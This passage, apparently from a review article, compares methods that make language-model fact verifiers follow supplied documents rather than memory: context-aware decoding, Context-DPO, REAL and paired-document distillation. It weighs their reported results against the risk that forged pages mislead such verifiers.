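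Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leaves the model's internals alone and changes how it chooses each word. The model computes the probability of every possible next word with the passage and again without it. The method then favours the words that the passage made more likely:

$$\tilde p(y)\propto\frac{p(y\mid\text{question, passage})^{1+a}}{p(y\mid\text{question})^{a}}$$

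The number $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used $a=0.5$ for summaries and $a=1$ for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose a verifier gives "true" a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.6 with it. Ordinary decoding returns "true". With $a=1$, "true" gets $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ and "false" gets $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the verdict changes to "false".

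In terms of odds, the verifier starts at 9 to 1 in favour of "true", and the passage divides this by 6, to 1.5 to 1. Context-aware decoding divides the odds by 6 again, to 0.25 to 1. That would be right if the verifier had two independent passages of equal strength, but it has only one.

Doubling the effect is still reasonable for a verifier that gives the passage too little weight. If a passage should divide the odds by 36 and the verifier divides them only by 6, setting $a=1$ corrects the error. If the verifier already gives the passage the right weight, the method gives it too much. The right value of $a$ therefore depends on the verifier, and possibly on the claim.

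Context-aware decoding applies the same formula whether or not the passage is true. Suppose the verifier correctly remembers that Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services, and a forged page naming Andy Jassy lowers the probability of the correct verdict from 0.9 to 0.6. Ordinary decoding would keep that verdict, but context-aware decoding would reverse it.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with the original passages and on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each passage with another name. A model scores on NQ-Swap only when it repeats the false name. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the one in the passage.

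| Model | Original, ordinary | Original, adjusted | Swapped, ordinary | Swapped, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 29.4 | 35.5 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8 | 32.1 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

LLaMA improved by about 10 points on genuine passages and became nearly four times as likely to repeat a planted falsehood from swapped ones. Both changes are improvements in the support task, but in the truth task the second measures how much easier the model became to mislead.

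FLAN-T5, the only one of these models trained to follow instructions, had much less to gain. Recent chat models probably also have less to gain, since they followed a single false statement more than 98% of the time in some tests. The benefit is uneven even on small models. When Li and colleagues applied context-aware decoding to Gemma 2B, its NQ-Swap score rose from 38.7% to 56.9%, but its score on a set of history-of-science questions fell from 29.9% to 16.9%.

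All of these tests used generated answers, and the method can fail with a verifier that can return "not enough information". Suppose the verifier has no passage and correctly gives that label a probability of 0.90, with 0.08 for "supported" and 0.02 for "refuted". An irrelevant passage changes these to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding still returns "not enough information". With $a=1$, however, the probability of "supported" rises to 0.54 and that of "not enough information" falls to 0.38, because the method penalises the label that was likely without a passage. A developer can avoid this by using a no-passage prompt that asks whether the claim is true, rather than one that asks what the evidence supports.

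The method could work less well when the model writes out its reasoning. The run without the passage includes everything the model has written so far, so once the reasoning quotes the decisive sentence, both runs contain it and differ less. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully reveal.

Later versions are meant to adjust the answer only when necessary, and Hagström and colleagues tested two of them. COIECD checks for signs of a conflict before it intervenes, and ACD weights the two runs by how uncertain the model is in each. ACD made models better at ignoring irrelevant passages but worse at following passages that contradicted what they remembered. The DRUID scores for irrelevant passages come from only about 17 examples, so the other datasets are better evidence for this trade-off.

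### Rewarding answers that follow altered passages

Training can build the same preference into the model, so it needs no special decoding. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of answers to questions about altered passages. They had GPT-4 write passages about well-known people, places and organisations, then replaced facts in them. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the American president. When the question is who is head of state of Moore's country, the preferred answer is Komšić, based on the passage, and the rejected answer is Charles III.

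The training uses direct preference optimisation, a common way of teaching a model to prefer one response to another. For a question and passage $x$, a faithful answer $y_f$ and a stubborn answer $y_s$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_f\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability for an untouched copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls as the faithful answer becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one.

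The next table gives the results on questions that depend on one altered fact. It uses Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, where lower values mean less reliance on memory.

| Model | Followed the passage, before | After | Memorization ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 29.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
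| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 65.4% | 13.5% |

The effect carried over to altered Natural Questions passages, where Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 98.4% of the time, up from 60.7%. Fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone raised Llama 3's score in the first test only from 35.8% to 36.9%. This suggests that the rejected answers matter, but such a small gain is odd and could also mean that the fine-tuning was too light.

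Bi and colleagues conclude from TruthfulQA scores, which changed by about two points at most, that the training does no harm. But they ran that test without passages, so a model that answers correctly from memory but changes its answer whenever a passage disagrees would score just as well.

The training gives good reason to expect that behaviour, because every training passage contains a falsehood and the preferred answer always repeats it. For the support task, this is a sensible way to discourage memory override, but its transfer from answers to verdicts needs to be tested. For the truth task, the same scores mean that the models became much easier to mislead. The training examples also never call for abstention, which a verifier needs when a passage doesn't settle the claim.

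### Training on missing evidence

REAL, the method that Deng and colleagues tested alongside their deletion experiments, trains the verifier to abstain. Each FEVER claim appears twice. With the full document, the verifier should give the correct label and cite the evidence. With the gold sentences deleted, it should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. For a claim $c$, a document $S$, a correct label $l^*$ and gold sentences $E^*$, the loss is:

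$$\mathcal L=-\log P(l^*,E^*\mid c,S)-\log P(\text{NEI},\varnothing\mid c,S\setminus E^*)$$

NEI stands for "not enough information", and $S\setminus E^*$ is the document without its gold sentences. The left-hand term penalises mistakes on the full document, and the right-hand term penalises the model for keeping its verdict when the gold sentences are removed.

Because FEVER's annotators missed many suitable sentences, deleting only the marked ones would often leave valid evidence behind, and the verifier would learn to abstain when it shouldn't. The researchers therefore had three other language models look for more evidence and added the sentences that at least two of them chose. On SciFact, REAL gave the right label and cited at least one gold sentence for 84.9% of claims with the added evidence, compared with 67.4% without it.

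Deng and colleagues compared REAL with ordinary fine-tuning on complete documents, using Llama 3.1 8B for both. On FEVER, REAL raised accuracy from the untrained model's 83.1% to 95.7%. Immediate Sensitivity, the share of that accuracy lost after one deletion, rose from 43.8% to 99.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning had slightly higher accuracy, 96.2%, but a sensitivity of only 10.8%. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the full document and accuracy after one deletion.

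| Dataset | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1 / 46.7 | 96.2 / 85.8 | 95.7 / 0.9 |
| SciFact | 82.7 / 43.2 | 90.0 / 81.2 | 89.4 / 7.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4 / 43.6 | 84.5 / 81.1 | 74.9 / 3.3 |
| Check-COVID | 83.1 / 45.9 | 87.9 / 79.8 | 88.9 / 6.5 |

The researchers trained only on FEVER, so the results on the other datasets show that the model learned to abstain on new subjects too. A smaller Qwen 2.5 model improved similarly.

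The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not entirely fair. The researchers left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the ordinarily fine-tuned model was trained only on supported and refuted claims, then tested on cases where the right response was to abstain. Its low sensitivity may be due more to the missing label than to memory. A better comparison would add FEVER's "not enough information" claims to the ordinary training, or pair some claims with unrelated documents. If REAL still did better, that would show that matching each document with its shortened version helps.

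The missing label also affects the accuracy comparison. On Climate-FEVER, REAL scored 9.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning, but the test always counted abstaining on a full document as a mistake, which favored a model that never abstains. When a correct label also needed a gold citation, REAL did better, by 68.7% to 61.9%. The same model trained on the added evidence without any deletions did better still, with 84.8% accuracy and 74.9% when a gold citation was also required, so the deletion training hurt performance on this dataset. Part of the reason may be that Climate-FEVER's documents are collections of separate sentences, in which a cautious verifier often has grounds to abstain.

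REAL clearly reduces one kind of memory override, in which a verifier gives a verdict that nothing in the document supports. It may not reduce another kind, in which the verifier contradicts relevant evidence in the document. A verifier could do well on REAL's training data by checking whether the document addresses the claim and, if it does, answering from memory. This shortcut would usually give the right label because FEVER's documents mostly agree with the facts.

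Deng and colleagues didn't test false passages, so we don't know how REAL affects how easily a verifier can be misled. Learning to abstain doesn't protect a verifier against a forged page that addresses the claim directly. If REAL does teach the verifier to read more closely, the verifier may accept such a page more often.

### Better answers with less use of the document

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, found a case in which training made a model more accurate but less responsive to its documents. They studied on-policy distillation, which trains a small model (the student) with the help of a larger one (the teacher). The student writes an answer, and at each word the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given every possible next word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

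The main student was Qwen3 4B, a base model without instruction training, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The questions were about scientific papers and came from two collections, QASPER and PeerQA. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied document and to abstain if it lacked the necessary evidence.

For each question, the researchers edited the fact that determined the answer and updated every mention that depended on it, for example changing a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4. In separate versions, they paraphrased that passage, deleted the evidence or added irrelevant paragraphs. For the edited pairs used in testing, people checked that each altered document supported only its new answer.

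They call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original document and then gives the same answer after the document has changed. The table shows the results on QASPER, in percent. The last column is the share of a response's relevant statements that the document supported.

| Training | Right on original | Right on altered | Bypass | Abstained after deletion | Statements supported |
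|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |
| Paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 | 65.4 |

Distillation raised the student's score by 3.4 points on the original documents and lowered it by 5.3 on the altered ones. Bypass rates are hard to compare directly because each model's rate covers only the questions it had answered correctly. The student kept an outdated answer on about 10% of all questions before distillation and 19% after.

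Accuracy rose almost as much on paraphrased documents as on the originals, so editing the text did not by itself lower the student model's accuracy. Accuracy fell when the evidence was changed or removed. On PeerQA, it rose by 2.1 points on original documents and fell by 2.6 on altered ones. A smaller student, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on both collections.

Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly the student favoured the original answer before training, with no document in the prompt. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter where it was strongest. The larger rise where the preference was strongest is good evidence that memory played a part. Deng and colleagues' deletion test has no such comparison with prior belief.

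Distillation avoided this effect when the researchers showed the teacher exactly which passage settled the question. The student then scored 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on altered ones, with a bypass rate of 14.8%, all better than before training. A teacher that can't reliably locate the evidence may rely more on its own knowledge, and the student may learn to do the same. However, someone has to mark the decisive passage for every training question.

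### Pairing documents that support different answers

The researchers' remedy, EP-OPD, trains the student on both the original and the altered document. They prove that one document per question isn't enough, because a student that memorises the answer to each question can fit such training data as well as a student that reads the document.

With two documents that support different answers, a student that ignores them can be right on only one. Suppose it gives the two answers probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, whichever document it receives. The two can't add up to more than 1, so its average loss on the pair has a minimum that no amount of memorising can get below:

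$$-\tfrac12(\log p_0+\log p_1)\ge\log 2$$

EP-OPD adds a term that makes each document favour its own answer over the other document's by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\max\{0,\;m-s(a_b\mid D_b)+s(a_{1-b}\mid D_b)\}$$

Here $a_b$ is the answer that document $D_b$ supports, and $s$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The term reaches zero only when switching the document reverses the student's preference.

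On QASPER, the 4-billion-parameter student kept 85% of distillation's gain on original documents and recovered 66% of the loss on altered ones. It was still worse than the untrained student at using altered documents and at abstaining. The margin mattered, because students trained on altered documents without it stopped giving some old answers but didn't switch to the new ones, which lowered bypass to 27.2% but left accuracy on altered documents at 38.5%.

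The same idea could close the gap in REAL. If a claim also appeared with altered evidence that reversed its label, a verifier that recognised the relevant sentences but answered from memory would get one of the two versions wrong. Schuster and colleagues' symmetric claims already have this structure, so they could be used to test REAL before anyone builds a larger training set.

Training on paired documents doesn't protect a verifier from falsehoods, because one document in each pair is deliberately false and the student learns to follow it. Xu and colleagues warn that following altered documents shouldn't count as a general measure of trustworthiness, since real evidence may be false or meant to mislead. In the truth task, some of the bypass that ordinary distillation produced would have been useful, because it preserved correct answers when the document was wrong.

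### Training for the support task and the truth task

None of these three training methods rewards a model for rejecting a false document. Adding such examples to the same training set would cause a problem unless the model could tell which task it was doing. Suppose a verifier correctly remembers that Matt Garman is chief executive and must judge that claim. The table shows the verdict it should give in each task and which methods train on that kind of document.

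| Document | Support task | Truth task | Training that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Garman | Supported | Supported | REAL, EP-OPD |
| Altered to name Jassy | Refuted | Supported, if there is good reason to distrust the page | Context-DPO, EP-OPD |
| Garman's name removed | Not enough information | Supported, from memory | REAL |

The tasks call for different verdicts on the altered and shortened documents, so a single setting that makes the verifier follow the text more closely can't be right for both tasks. Even for the truth task, the text of a well-made forgery may contain no clue that it is false. The verifier also has to judge the source, which the training examples in REAL, Context-DPO and EP-OPD don't teach it to do.

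A developer could instead train a verifier only for the support task, then decide separately how much weight to give its verdict. If the verifier classifies a page as contradicting the Garman claim, a second program can use Bayes' rule to combine that result with the model's prior verdict and the reliability of the source. PAVE's stability method also chooses between memory and evidence for each claim, but it ignores the source.
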